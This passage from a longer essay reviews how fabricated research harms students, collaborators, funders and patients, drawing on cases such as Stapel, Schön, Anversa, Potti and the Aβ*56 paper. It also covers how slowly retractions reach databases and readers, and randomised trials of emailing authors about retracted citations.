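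A warning on a thesis especially needs to explain where the fabricated data came from. The library catalogue lists the student as the author, often the only one, so a label such as "contains fabricated data" would look like an accusation against her. If someone else supplied the data, the university would have to name that person to be fair to her.

A notice on a thesis would also have to identify the affected chapters. A journal can retract one of a student's articles and leave the others alone, but a thesis combines them in one document. A note against each affected chapter would warn readers about the false experiments without withdrawing the sound ones. The introduction and conclusion might need notes as well, since they draw on all the chapters. The committees investigating Diederik Stapel faced a similar problem with his purely theoretical papers, which they judged by how far the main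 conclusions depended on fraudulent publications.

Retracting the articles does not correct the thesis. The 18 theses had 29 associated articles, some of which differed slightly from the corresponding chapters. When a journal retracts one of these articles, the notice appears on the article, but the chapter with the same data remains in the university's online research archive. Some chapters never become articles, so no journal will issue a notice about them.

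Repositories have no single way of marking a thesis based on fabricated data. A library could add a note to the catalogue entry, attach a correction to the file or restrict access to the text. None of these would change printed copies or PDFs that people had already downloaded.

The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees arranged for the university boards to inform journals and funders of their verdicts, but their published procedure does not mention the libraries that held the theses. A reader who finds one of the ten theses in a catalogue may therefore see no warning, and would need to know about the committees' separate list to learn of the verdict. Studies of Stapel's work counted citations to his papers, so they do not show whether researchers still rely on the theses. That would be hard to measure because the main citation databases mostly cover journal articles.

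### The Sezen case at Columbia

Students can also lose years to a false result even when their own theses contain no invented data. Bengü Sezen received a doctorate in chemistry from Columbia University in 2005, after reporting new ways to make carbon–hydrogen bonds react. These bonds are common in organic molecules but usually hard to alter selectively, so other chemists had good reason to build on her work. Her supervisor, Dalibor Sames, retracted several of their joint papers in 2006, when his laboratory could not reproduce the results. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the federal health agencies, later found that she had falsified and fabricated data.

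The magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* reported in 2011, based on the investigators' documents, that other students in the group had spent considerable time trying to repeat and extend her reactions. Some left the group after failing to do so.

Students who tried to reproduce invented reactions were in some ways worse off than Stapel's students, who received data that supported their predictions and could at least write a thesis. When a student's attempts keep failing, her supervisor may conclude that she is bad at laboratory work. Her failures are correct results, but she will have trouble publishing them while everyone believes the original. If she leaves without a degree, there is no thesis to correct or paper to retract, and a study of citations will not show that the fraud affected her.

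Columbia revoked Sezen's doctorate, while Stapel's students kept theirs. This difference follows from the test that the Dutch committees used, since Sezen had fabricated the data and Stapel's students had not. Revoking a degree is a judgement on its holder, so readers of the thesis still need a separate warning that its results are false.

### What happens to innocent collaborators

In their interim report, the Stapel committees described how students had difficulty extending temporary contracts and applying for grants, and faced a stigma that could last for much of their careers. Some of the students were demoralised. The Scientist quoted the Oxford social psychologist Miles Hewstone, who expected the affair to be "particularly devastating for the young people" Stapel worked with.

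In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens (2019) examined whether such effects are general by comparing earlier collaborators of scientists guilty of misconduct with similar researchers who had no such connection. The cases came from the Office of Research Integrity, and the collaborators had no part in the misconduct. After a case became public, the collaborators received 8% to 9% fewer citations than the control group.

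For someone whose work normally gets ten citations a year, this would mean losing about one. The penalty is small, but it falls on people who did nothing wrong. It is similar in size to the loss Lu and colleagues found for authors' earlier papers.

Average citation losses can also hide differences between co-authors. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) compared eminent and less eminent co-authors of retracted papers. The eminent authors' earlier work lost few citations, while that of less eminent authors lost substantially more, especially if they had published the retracted paper with somebody eminent. A doctoral student who publishes with a famous professor is the less eminent co-author in such a pair. Readers may assume that the junior author made the mistake, or they may know the professor's other work well enough to keep trusting it.

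Citations are only a rough guide to a career, particularly for a new researcher with few papers. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2025) examined whether authors kept publishing at all. They linked the Retraction Watch database to publication records and to a service that tracks attention in the news and on social media. Authors often stopped publishing around the time of a retraction, and were more likely to stop if they had less experience or if the retraction attracted wide attention.

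Authors who stayed in research after a retraction kept and formed more collaborations than similar authors without one, although the co-authors they kept tended to be less senior and less productive. Those who stayed may already have had more secure jobs or stronger reputations than those who left.

We can't tell from these findings how many innocent students leave research because of a retraction. The study includes authors who committed fraud, authors who made honest mistakes, and co-authors who did neither. Many young researchers also take other jobs after their doctorate, so some would have stopped publishing anyway.

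Stapel's students faced a more direct loss than the citation studies measure. Those studies, by Hussinger and Pellens and by Jin and colleagues, examined how a scandal affects researchers who have other work. A new graduate may have only two or three articles, all from her thesis. If journals retract them, she has to apply for her next job with almost no publications, even if every employer believes she is innocent.

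## Research programmes and clinical trials that followed false results

A fabricated result can also mislead scientists who have never worked with the person who invented it. Suppose a cure for some disease would be worth $1 billion, and a research programme to find it would cost $50 million. The programme is worth funding only if its chance of success is above 5%. Specialists might put the chance at 1% before the effect is reported, and at 20% after a striking paper in a leading journal reports it. The fabricated result would then make the programme seem well worth funding when it is not.

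Funding for research based on a false result pays for staff and equipment, and soon many people's jobs depend on the result being right. Some of these people also review one another's papers and grant applications.

Other laboratories can check the result by repeating the experiment, but a failed attempt may mean only that they did it badly. Suppose scientists think a reported effect has a 50% chance of being real, and three laboratories try to reproduce it and fail. If each laboratory had a 90% chance of reproducing a real effect, the three failures should lower the probability that it is real to about 0.1%. But if scientists believe the technique is so difficult that each laboratory had only a 20% chance, the same failures should lower it only to about 34%. A false result can therefore survive much longer if the experiment has a reputation for being difficult.

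### Schön's molecular transistors

A transistor uses an electric field to control the current through a material. At Bell Labs, Jan Hendrik Schön claimed to have made transistors by coating organic crystals with a thin insulating layer of aluminium oxide. He said that a strong enough field across this layer could even turn the crystals into superconductors, which carry current without resistance. He published 74 papers in two and a half years, 15 of them in *Nature* and *Science*, according to Times Higher Education's *For whom the Bell tolls?*

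Many groups tried to repeat the work and failed. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes how they wondered whether the technique was just extremely hard to master. Physicists estimated that superconductivity would need a field of about 80 million volts per centimetre, which destroys most insulating layers. Arthur Ramirez's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory reached about 15 million. In a widely circulated preprint, Schön reported that his own layers typically failed at about 23 million, so only a rare sample would reach 80 million. His figures encouraged the idea that the technique was hard, and a group that had ruined dozens of samples could think this was normal and keep trying.

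Testing one of Schön's own devices would have been better, but John Singleton at Oxford tried and failed to borrow one. The committee that later investigated Schön couldn't get one either. All the devices had broken or gone missing, and the coating machine at his old university in Germany no longer produced films of the required strength.

Physicists discovered the fraud because graphs in different papers looked suspiciously alike, not because two years of attempts had failed. The committee then examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. It judged that Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get results as precise as the preprint's.

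Schön's false results misled other physicists for less than three years. Bell Labs withdrew six US patent applications, but the main harm was probably the time other physicists lost. Ramirez still credited the Bell Labs group with making working devices from single organic crystals. In 2002 he and others hoped some of the more dramatic effects would also turn out to be real. Azoulay and colleagues write that later work suggests Schön's transistor effect is impossible in the materials he used.

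### Anversa's cardiac stem cells

Piero Anversa's claims about the heart attracted money and patients for much longer. In 2001, at New York Medical College, he and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that bone marrow stem cells had regrown damaged heart muscle in mice. Most cardiologists believed heart muscle could not regrow. In 2003 his group reported that the heart had its own stem cells, which carried a protein called c-kit. Injecting these cells into rats reportedly restored up to 70% of the damaged muscle, according to *Cell Therapy in the Treatment of Coronary Heart Disease*.

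The researchers Charles Murry and Loren Field had already tried the bone marrow experiment in the late 1990s. They saw no new heart cells and never published the result, according to *He Promised to Restore Damaged Hearts. Harvard Says It Was Scientific Malpractice*, a New York Times article that WRAL republished. When they heard Anversa's claim, they assumed they had missed something and tried again, but still saw no new heart cells. In 2004 they and two other groups published their failures to reproduce Anversa's result.

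Anversa's collaborator Bernardo Nadal-Ginard answered Murry at a scientific meeting by comparing the experiment to singing opera. Nadal-Ginard said that he couldn't sing like Plácido Domingo however hard he tried, and that Murry couldn't either. Other scientists came to call this the virtuoso defence. Harvard hired Anversa in 2007, three years after the failed replications.

Junior scientists in Anversa's own laboratory had similar trouble. One of them, Nathan Tucker, told Reuters (2022) that he and his colleagues often could not find c-kit cells in heart tissue, but that someone else would do the same procedure the next day and find plenty. Eight members of the laboratory took their concerns to Brigham and Women's Hospital, the Harvard teaching hospital where they worked, in November 2012. Harvard and the hospital took almost six years to finish their investigation.

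In 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended that journals retract 31 papers from Piero Anversa's laboratories. Harvard held Anversa responsible for misconduct in eight papers, some of them unpublished, and a grant application. He denies any wrongdoing and blames a colleague. By 2022 journals had retracted 19 of his papers, but *Nature* had not retracted the 2001 paper that started research on repairing hearts with stem cells.

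The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has spent at least $588 million since 2001 on research into whether adult stem cells can heal hearts, according to Reuters. It awarded more than $249 million of that after March 2013, when the federal government already knew about the allegations. Anversa received $45 million as sole investigator. Two of his collaborators sat on NIH panels that reviewed grants in this area, Roberto Bolli on six and Mark Sussman on eight, although NIH rules barred them from judging their own or their collaborators' applications.

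Not all of the $588 million depended on Anversa, since many of the studies used other kinds of cells. Most researchers in the field have faced no accusation. In 2001 the US government restricted funding for embryonic stem cell research, which would probably have pushed money towards adult cells anyway. The NIH defended its grants, saying that a substantial body of animal research supported them.

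#### Trials in patients

At least 5,000 people worldwide, including babies, have taken part in studies of adult stem cells for the heart, but only some of these studies relied on Anversa's findings. The German cardiologist Bodo-Eckehard Strauer, who had no connection with Anversa, treated the first patient in 2001 and reported large improvements in later trials. In 2013 critics found 200 discrepancies in 48 papers from Strauer's laboratory, and his university later found evidence of misconduct. Strauer's unreliable results may therefore also have helped sustain belief in the hypothesis.

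The trial most closely tied to Anversa was SCIPIO, which he ran with Bolli. In its first stage, doctors injected c-kit cells into the hearts of 16 patients. In 2011 the researchers reported better heart function and less scar tissue, and Bolli suggested this might be the biggest revolution in heart medicine of his lifetime. That year, reviewers gave the highest possible score to his application for an NIH grant to study cardiac stem cells, according to DAIC (2011), a cardiology magazine.

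*The Lancet* attached an expression of concern to the SCIPIO paper in 2014 but did not retract it until 2019. In the meantime, an NIH-funded trial called CONCERT-HF began testing the same kind of cell in more patients. In 2016, doctors perforated one patient's heart while preparing for the treatment, and the patient died. The NIH paused the trial in October 2018, when it had about 125 patients. The patients did not learn about SCIPIO's problems until that December, more than five years after the federal government heard of the allegations against Anversa's laboratory.

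The NIH official in charge said none of the disputed papers related specifically to CONCERT-HF, according to KQED's *Government intervenes in heart study following concerns about underlying research*. Another official told the New York Times that Anversa's work had been a "catalyst" for the trial, but that the agency did not believe the cells could turn into heart muscle. WRAL puts the trial's cost at $7.9 million, while Cardiovascular Business puts it at $63 million.

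CONCERT-HF found no significant improvement in heart function or scar size. *Regenerating Damaged Myocardium* reports that 6.5% of patients who received only c-kit cells had a major cardiac event, compared with 28% of those on placebo (p = 0.043). This is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers compared several treatments on several outcomes, so one result just below the usual threshold of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. *Cardiac regeneration following myocardial infarction* adds that no single type of event differed significantly between the groups.

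Some of the science has survived in a weaker form. In 2014 Jeffery Molkentin's team traced what happened to c-kit cells and found that too few became heart muscle to be useful. But *Basic and Translational Research in Cardiac Repair and Regeneration* counts at least 50 animal studies, by 26 independent groups, in which the cells helped the heart to pump. It suggests that the cells release substances that reduce inflammation and scarring and encourage new blood vessels. If so, researchers who were trying to regrow heart muscle found a more modest effect instead.

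### Gene signatures at Duke

Anil Potti, a cancer researcher at Duke University, offered doctors a way to choose each patient's chemotherapy. In a 2006 paper in *Nature Medicine*, he and his colleagues compared laboratory cancer cells that a drug killed easily with others that resisted it. They combined genes whose activity differed between the two groups into a "signature", and predicted that patients whose tumours matched the sensitive cells would respond to the drug.

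Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the calculations because doctors there wanted to use the method. They found that some gene lists were shifted by one row, so each entry named the gene next to the correct one. For some drugs, the labels for sensitive and resistant cells were reversed. Doctors who followed a test with this error would give a drug to the patients least likely to benefit from it.

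Baggerly and Coombes worked mostly from published data, so nobody could blame their findings on a lack of laboratory skill. They still struggled to get medical journals to publish their criticisms, and a full account appeared in 2009 in a statistics journal, the *Annals of Applied Statistics*. By then Duke was running three trials that used the signatures to choose chemotherapy for people with lung or breast cancer.

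Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked outside experts to review the method, but did not give them a new critique from Baggerly and Coombes. The trials resumed early in 2010 but stopped again that July, when a newsletter, *The Cancer Letter*, revealed that Potti had falsely claimed to have been a Rhodes scholar. Duke closed them permanently in November, after more than 100 patients had enrolled. The journal retracted the 2006 paper in January 2011.

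The patients received drugs that doctors already used for their cancers, which limited the possible harm. But they had joined the trials believing that a reliable test would determine which drug they received. If the test was useless, the choice was no better than chance, and it could have been worse if the labels were reversed.

In 2015 the Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had used false data in papers and a grant application. In the application, he had claimed that 6 of 33 patients responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. He neither admitted nor denied the findings. Doctors still use gene activity to guide cancer treatment, because other groups had developed tests from separate evidence. One such test, Oncotype DX, helps doctors decide which women with early breast cancer can safely avoid chemotherapy.

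### The 2006 amyloid paper

The effect of a false result is harder to judge when it supports a theory that many scientists already accept. According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of the protein amyloid beta starts the chain of damage in Alzheimer's disease. But the amount of amyloid in the brain's plaques, the large deposits typical of the disease, did not match the severity of memory loss very well. In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and their colleagues at the University of Minnesota offered an explanation in *Nature*. They reported that a small cluster of amyloid molecules, which they named Aβ*56, appeared in mice as their memory declined, and that injecting it into healthy rats impaired their memory.

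In 2022 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* that the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag had found signs of altered images in the paper. *Nature* retracted it in June 2024, when it had about 2,500 citations. The notice described spliced, duplicated and partly erased images. Lesné disagreed with the retraction, while Ashe agreed to it but maintained that the conclusions were right. Altered images make the evidence unreliable but do not show that the experiments never took place, so this case is less clear than Schön's.

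Critics argue that the 2006 paper on Aβ*56 misdirected Alzheimer's research for 16 years. It appeared when many scientists were losing confidence in the amyloid hypothesis, and it seemed to show that this form of the amyloid protein directly caused memory loss. Piller reported that annual NIH funding for projects on amyloid clusters and Alzheimer's rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. Researchers with other theories had long complained that they could not get grants. Several groups looked for Aβ*56 and could not find it, which should have been a warning.

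Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis reply that it never depended on this paper. Scientists had proposed it by the early 1990s, largely because inherited mutations that affect amyloid production cause Alzheimer's at an early age. People with Down's syndrome, who carry an extra copy of the gene from which the body makes amyloid, usually develop plaques by middle age. Other laboratories had reported harmful amyloid clusters before 2006.

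Drug companies generally did not aim at Aβ*56 either. The antibody lecanemab, fully approved by US regulators in 2023, targets larger clusters of amyloid-beta. Its developers drew on research into a Swedish family with an inherited form of Alzheimer's. In its main trial, patients on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than those on placebo. The difference was small enough that doctors still argue over whether patients would notice it.

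This reply defends the hypothesis convincingly, because the genetic evidence would be just as strong if Lesné had never published. It does not settle whether the paper affected how funders divided their money. The $287 million covered every kind of amyloid cluster, and interest in them was already growing, so only part of the increase could be due to Aβ*56. The groups that searched for Aβ*56 lost time. For the rest of the field, the paper more likely strengthened a preference funders already had than created a new one.

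### What happens to a field after a retraction

After a fraud is exposed, scientists may abandon sound work on the same subject. Azoulay and colleagues measured this using 1,104 biomedical papers retracted by 2009. They first sorted the papers by whether their results were still usable. The results of 202 papers remained valid, for example when the retraction was only because the journal had published the paper twice. Another 289 papers were doubtful, and 589 contained results that nobody should build on, because of fraud or serious error.

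Azoulay and colleagues used PubMed's related-articles feature to find each retracted paper's neighbours. Professional indexers label every article in PubMed with subject terms from a fixed list, and the feature ranks articles largely by how many of these terms they share. An article's labels do not depend on which papers it cites. They excluded related articles that shared an author with the retracted paper, so that a loss of citations would not simply reflect distrust of the same people.

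They then compared each related article with those printed just before and after it in the journal, as Furman's team had done for the retracted papers. If related articles lost more citations after the retraction than their neighbours did, the retraction was the likely cause. They also compared whole fields in a similar way to study new papers and funding.

Their statistical model gives a coefficient, β, for each outcome, meaning a change of e^β − 1. The first two rows of the table cover all retractions, and the other rows cover only papers whose results nobody should build on.

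| Outcome after retraction | β | Change relative to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to the retracted paper | −1.171 | −69% |
| Citations to related articles | −0.059 | −6% |
| New papers in the field | −0.309 | −27% |
| NIH grants linked to the field | −1.152 | −68% |
| NIH money linked to the field | −1.363 | −74% |

These fields were very narrow, averaging only about four new papers a year, so a 27% fall would mean roughly one fewer paper a year.

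Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant towards a field only if it led to a related paper within three years. If a scientist kept her grant but moved to another subject, the whole grant would disappear from the field's total. The 74% fall in funding therefore doesn't mean that the NIH cut these scientists' funding by three-quarters.

Some of the citation losses look like sensible caution. Related articles lost no citations when the retracted paper's results were still valid. Those that had cited an unreliable paper before its retraction lost about 15% of their citations, whereas older articles that the retracted paper had cited gained about 6%. Researchers who stayed in the field seem to have gone back to earlier work and built on it.

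Reputation may also play a part. When a retracted paper's results were unusable, related articles lost about 8% of their citations if the cause was deliberate deception, but none on average if it was an honest mistake. University scientists also cited related articles about 5% less, while company scientists cited them about as often as before. Both groups turned away from the retracted papers themselves to the same extent. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that academics worry more about what their peers will think if they work in a tainted field. But they acknowledge other explanations. For instance, fraud in one paper may be a reason to suspect undiscovered fraud in others, in which case avoiding the field would be reasonable.

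In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. After his fraud came to light, South Korea cut its investment in stem cell research for five years, and many scientists avoided everything connected with his work, including a useful idea. In 2007 Harvard researchers showed that some of his lesser claims pointed to another way of producing stem cells, from unfertilised eggs.

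Researchers who still believe the heart has its own stem cells say something similar happened to them. In *Role of c-Kit in Myocardial Regeneration and Aging*, they call the Anversa retractions a "tsunami" for the field. But they have an interest in defending their work, and Molkentin's experiments gave other scientists a good reason to leave the field. Steven Houser, a former president of the American Heart Association, told Reuters that the hypothesis had lost support because of careful science, not the fraud.

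A field can shrink after a retraction without being worse off. If 27% fewer papers appear, some of the missing papers would have built on the false result and others would have been useful. The total doesn't show how many there were of each kind.

### Estimating the money lost

In *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications*, Stern, Casadevall and colleagues (2014) estimated how much NIH money had gone into American papers that journals retracted for misconduct, based on the grants each paper acknowledged. The total for 1992 to 2012 was about $58 million, less than 1% of the NIH budget, according to Retraction Watch's *How much money does scientific fraud waste?* (2014). The average was $392,582 per paper, which implies that the total covers about 149 papers.

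This estimate covers only the money that produced the false papers, so it leaves out what other people spent because they believed them. It also excludes papers that journals have not retracted and money from other funders. Scientific American's *Dollar Costs of Scientific Misconduct Smaller Than Feared* notes that there are also significant indirect costs.

The $588 million that the NIH spent on adult stem cells and the heart, by contrast, overstates the loss, because it includes sound research and studies that the agency would have funded even if Anversa had never published. But if only a tenth of that money depended on his results, the loss would be about $59 million, as much as Stern's total for all the retracted papers over two decades. The real share is unknown and could be much higher or lower.

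To calculate the waste properly, we would need to know what funders and scientists would have done without the false result. Let S be the amount they spent on the false lead, S₀ the amount they would have spent on the same question anyway, and B the value of anything useful they found with the extra money. The net loss is then

S − S₀ − B.

Only S appears in any records, and even S is often hard to separate from the rest of a field's spending. The formula also counts the extra money at face value, but the research that money displaced might have been worth more or less.

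Azoulay and colleagues could measure how retractions harmed neighbouring work because a retraction has a date, and because they could compare the affected articles with others that the retraction should not have affected. The publication of a false result also has a date, but a field would grow after a genuine discovery too, so growth alone can't show how much work was wasted. Scientists also follow many honest ideas that turn out to be wrong, and some of those who pursued a fabricated result might otherwise have pursued one of these.

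Much of the work wasted on false results leaves no record. A laboratory that fails to reproduce a famous result often publishes nothing, as Murry and Field did at first. The physicists who tried to make Schön's aluminium oxide films probably paid for many of their attempts from general research budgets, so a search of grant records for his name would miss those attempts.

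## How slowly corrections spread, and attempts to speed them up

People who rely on a false result can stop only when a warning reaches them. First, someone has to suspect the paper, and a journal has to investigate and publish a notice. Databases then have to add the notice to their records, and researchers have to see it there. Researchers who have already published work that used the result have to correct that work too. A delay at any stage holds up the later ones, so speeding up one stage may do little to get the warning to doctors and scientists sooner.

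### From publication to the notice

Xu and colleagues measured the first two stages together. For the 1,330 retracted trials in VITALITY, the median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months. The middle half took between 12.1 and 89.8 months, so about a quarter of the trials went unretracted for seven and a half years or more. The true delay is probably longer, because these figures exclude false trials that nobody has caught yet.

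It is harder to say how much of this time passes before anyone suspects a paper, because the date of the first suspicion is rarely known. The case of the bone researcher Yoshihiro Sato is an exception. Alison Avenell, of the University of Aberdeen, had concerns about his data by 2006, when she was working on a Cochrane review. Ten years later, she and three colleagues in New Zealand published an analysis of 33 trials by Sato's group. Among other problems, they found improbably fast recruitment and results far better than anyone else's.

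Avenell, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers*, followed 12 of these trials, all of which had recorded hip fractures and appeared in influential journals. The gap between publication and retraction ranged from 6 to 22 years, with a median of 11.

Journals had retracted six of the 12 by the end of July 2016. That September, the editor of the journal that published the analysis sent the results of that journal's own investigation to every journal with an affected trial. The other six retractions took another 7 to 31 months. All the editors had the same information by the same date, so most of this two-year spread probably came from how the journals handled the evidence.

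Avenell and two of the New Zealand researchers, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland, also investigated Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher at Kashan University of Medical Sciences in Iran. In 2019 they reported 172 papers on his clinical trials to the journals, alleging unethical conduct, irregular data and results that did not match the study designs. By 2026, according to Retraction Watch, journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38 and put some other editorial notice on 41. The remaining 70 (41%) had no warning. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication.

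The researchers found little evidence that any type of notice reduced citations. Citations rose until 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined, whether or not a paper had a notice. The average notice arrived when citations were near their peak.

This result differs from most controlled studies of retraction in general, which found that retracted papers lose a substantial share of their citations. One likely reason is that only 23 of the 102 notices on Asemi's papers were retractions. Some of the others were also hard to find. The researchers say Springer Nature and Thieme posted many editors' notes on the articles' web pages, but databases did not index them and the publishers seldom updated them. The study also included so few retracted papers that it could have missed a moderate effect of retraction itself.

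Jodi Schneider, who led the study of the Matsuyama trial, doubts that the finding applies to other authors. The researchers think it does, because Asemi's trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. That variety makes a single unusual journal an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out something peculiar to Asemi's work or field.

### From the notice to the reader

By July 2019 journals had retracted all 12 of the Sato trials that Avenell's team followed, but PubMed marked only nine as retracted. Ovid Medline, a commercial service based on the same index, marked seven. It had missed two papers that the journal *Neurology* had retracted three years earlier.

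Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, compared how databases labelled 150 retracted papers from 50 journals. They chose the papers from PubMed's list of retracted publications, so PubMed was bound to get a perfect score, and the other databases' scores are more informative.

| Database | Sampled papers in the database | Labelled as retracted | Included or linked to the notice |
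|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 150 | 150 (100%) | 147 (98%) |
| Web of Science | 138 | 82 (59%) | 58 (42%) |
| Scopus | 146 | 73 (50%) | 73 (50%) |
| CINAHL | 23 | 0 | 0 |

Publishers were inconsistent too. Suelzer's team checked their websites against seven recommendations from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and only 70 of the 150 papers met all seven. Nine had no label on the web page. Only 31 of the 50 journals marked all three of their sampled PDFs the same way. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that more than 20% of full texts were unlabelled on publishers' websites.

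Links to a notice do not always work. In 2020, twelve years after *Chest* published the notice about the Matsuyama trial, Schneider's team looked for it in eight databases, and only one consistently led to the full text.

Many researchers miss retraction notices even when they are easy to find. Of the 847 systematic reviews in VITALITY that had pooled a retracted trial, 324 (38.3%) appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. Some of these reviewers would have finished their work before the retraction, but publication delays can't explain the longest gaps between retraction and review.

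*Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021) describes a fraudulent trial that reported in 2003 that two blood pressure drugs worked better together than either did alone. *The Lancet* retracted it in 2009. A Cochrane review used its data in 2014 without mentioning the retraction, and British and Australian guidelines then drew on that review. By January 2021 the trial had received 173 citations since its retraction, 59 of them in reviews.

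Retractions also take time to have their full effect on citations. Researchers who tracked 218 retracted trials month by month found that citations fell by 22.9% in the month after retraction, relative to the expected trend. They then fell by a further 1.9% a month over the next two years. At these rates, citations after two years would be

0.771 × 0.981²⁴ ≈ 0.49

of the expected number. It would therefore take about two years for citations to fall by half, although the estimate of the initial drop is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 38.2%).

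### From the reader to a corrected paper

Correcting a paper that relied on a false result is the slowest stage, and often never happens. By August 2016, 68 reviews, guidelines and clinical trials had cited at least one of the 12 Sato trials. Avenell and colleagues judged that removing those trials would probably change the findings of 13 of the 32 reviews and guidelines that had used or discussed them as evidence. When they checked again in November 2018, they found a correction to only one of the 68.

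That one was a 2006 meta-analysis by Cockayne and colleagues, which reported that vitamin K cut the odds of a hip fracture by 77% (odds ratio 0.23, interval 0.12 to 0.47). The original paper also gave the result without the three Sato trials, because his patients came from a single centre and had an unusually high risk of fracture. Without them, the odds ratio was 0.30 (interval 0.05 to 1.74), so the remaining trials could not show whether vitamin K helped. The corrected article of 2018 gives the same figures.

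Cockayne's team published the correct result in their 2006 meta-analysis, but only as a secondary analysis. In 2011 a Japanese osteoporosis guideline cited the meta-analysis as its only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures, and did not mention the weaker result from the secondary analysis. The correction to the meta-analysis came in 2018, too late to change what the 2011 guideline said.

The problem goes beyond Sato's trials. Kataoka and colleagues followed 98 retracted trials from many research groups. None of the 77 reviews and guidelines that had used a trial after its retraction published a correction. Among those that had used a trial before its retraction, 6 of 130 reviews (5%) and 2 of 18 guidelines (11%) published one.

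### Preprints and the MIT case

Retraction has an accepted procedure, but if a preprint turns out to be unreliable before any journal accepts it, no editor is responsible for investigating it. The server hosting it has usually checked little beyond its subject and format. The authors can withdraw it, but they may be the least willing to do so.

In late 2024, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint about artificial intelligence and materials discovery. The student claimed that a large American company had introduced an AI tool in stages among 1,018 scientists, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two well-known MIT economists praised the work, newspapers reported it, and other researchers began discussing it as evidence that AI could speed up science. The student had also submitted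 the paper to a leading economics journal.

In January 2025 a computer scientist asked the two economists how the technology worked and how the experiment could have taken place. When they couldn't resolve his doubts, they reported them to MIT. That May, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings. It gave no detailed reasons, citing student privacy, so it has not publicly established that the student fabricated the data.

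MIT had told the student to withdraw the preprint from arXiv, the server that hosted it, but he had not. MIT understood that only an author could request a withdrawal, so it had to ask arXiv to act without him. It also asked the journal to stop considering the paper. The preprint has since been marked as withdrawn. arXiv normally adds a withdrawal notice as the newest version and leaves the older ones available, so a link to the first version may still lead to the disputed results.

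The process took about six months, much less than the median for retracted trials. But it depended on a university willing to investigate and announce the outcome. It is unclear who would have done either if the author had worked alone or for a company. Most retraction databases also focus on journal articles and conference papers, so a tool that checks references against them may miss a withdrawn preprint.

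### Two trials of telling the authors

If authors keep relying on retracted papers because they haven't heard about the retractions, telling them might help. Two groups of researchers tested this in randomised trials.

The larger one used RetractoBot, a program that emails researchers when a journal retracts a paper they have cited. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford built it because researchers otherwise learn of such a retraction only if they happen to see the notice. RetractoBot gets its citation data from Scopus and, according to the institute's *RetractoBot* page, covers more than 20,000 retracted papers and over 400,000 papers that cite them.

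In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided retracted papers into two groups. They emailed authors who had cited any of the 7,958 papers in the first group and sent nothing about the 7,963 in the second. They delivered 246,749 emails between 8 January and 7 February 2024, about 31 for each paper in the first group. After waiting three months for articles already in press to appear, they counted new citations of both groups for a year.

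The emails made no significant difference. The estimated effect on the citation rate was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to 0.041. If these figures are on the logarithmic scale usual for this kind of model, the estimate is a 0.7% fall in citations, and the interval runs from a 5% fall to a 4% rise. Several alternative analyses planned in advance gave the same result.

Each email also asked whether the author already knew about the retractions. Of the 15,667 who replied, 12,631 (80.6%) had not known about any of the retractions in their email. That suggests the notices were not reaching people, but the replies amount to only about 6% of the emails, and those who already knew may have been less likely to answer. Some journals would also have retracted the paper long after the author cited it, when she had no reason to check.

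The smaller trial dealt with reviews and guidelines, which have more influence on patients. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues found 88 reviews and guidelines that had used at least one of 27 retracted trials by Sato and his frequent co-author Jun Iwamoto as evidence without acknowledging the retraction. They judged that 45 of the 88 (51%) would probably have different findings without the retracted trials. For 39 of the 45, the change would be substantial, such as a benefit disappearing.

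These shares are much higher than those in the studies that recalculated meta-analyses across medicine. Sato and Iwamoto often published several trials on the same question, in patients few other researchers had studied, so there was little genuine evidence to outweigh theirs. The assessment also relied partly on judgement, though two people made it independently and agreed on 85% of the publications.

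The team randomly assigned each publication to one of four groups. They emailed either the contact author alone or up to three authors, with or without copying in the journal's editor. Every email listed the retracted trials and included a copy of the recipient's paper with the relevant citations highlighted. The team sent up to two reminders to authors who did not answer.

Two of the 88 publications had already dealt with the problem by then, so the team emailed about the other 86 and received replies about 44. Writing to up to three authors brought a reply in 63% of cases, compared with 40% for one author. Copying in the editor made no difference. A year later, only nine publications had any public response. Five had published letters, three had published notices, and one had been retracted. About half of these responses were not linked from the original article, so its readers would not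 have known they existed.

The team emailed everyone, so the trial could compare ways of sending a warning but could not show what would have happened without one. The emails probably prompted most of the nine responses, since no author or editor who replied had already been planning a correction. Even so, about nine in ten publications remained uncorrected.

### Why the emails did so little

The two trials measured different things, and their disappointing results probably have different causes. RetractoBot was meant to prevent future citations, but it emailed only people who had already cited the paper. Many of them would never have cited it again, and anyone citing it for the first time would not have been emailed.

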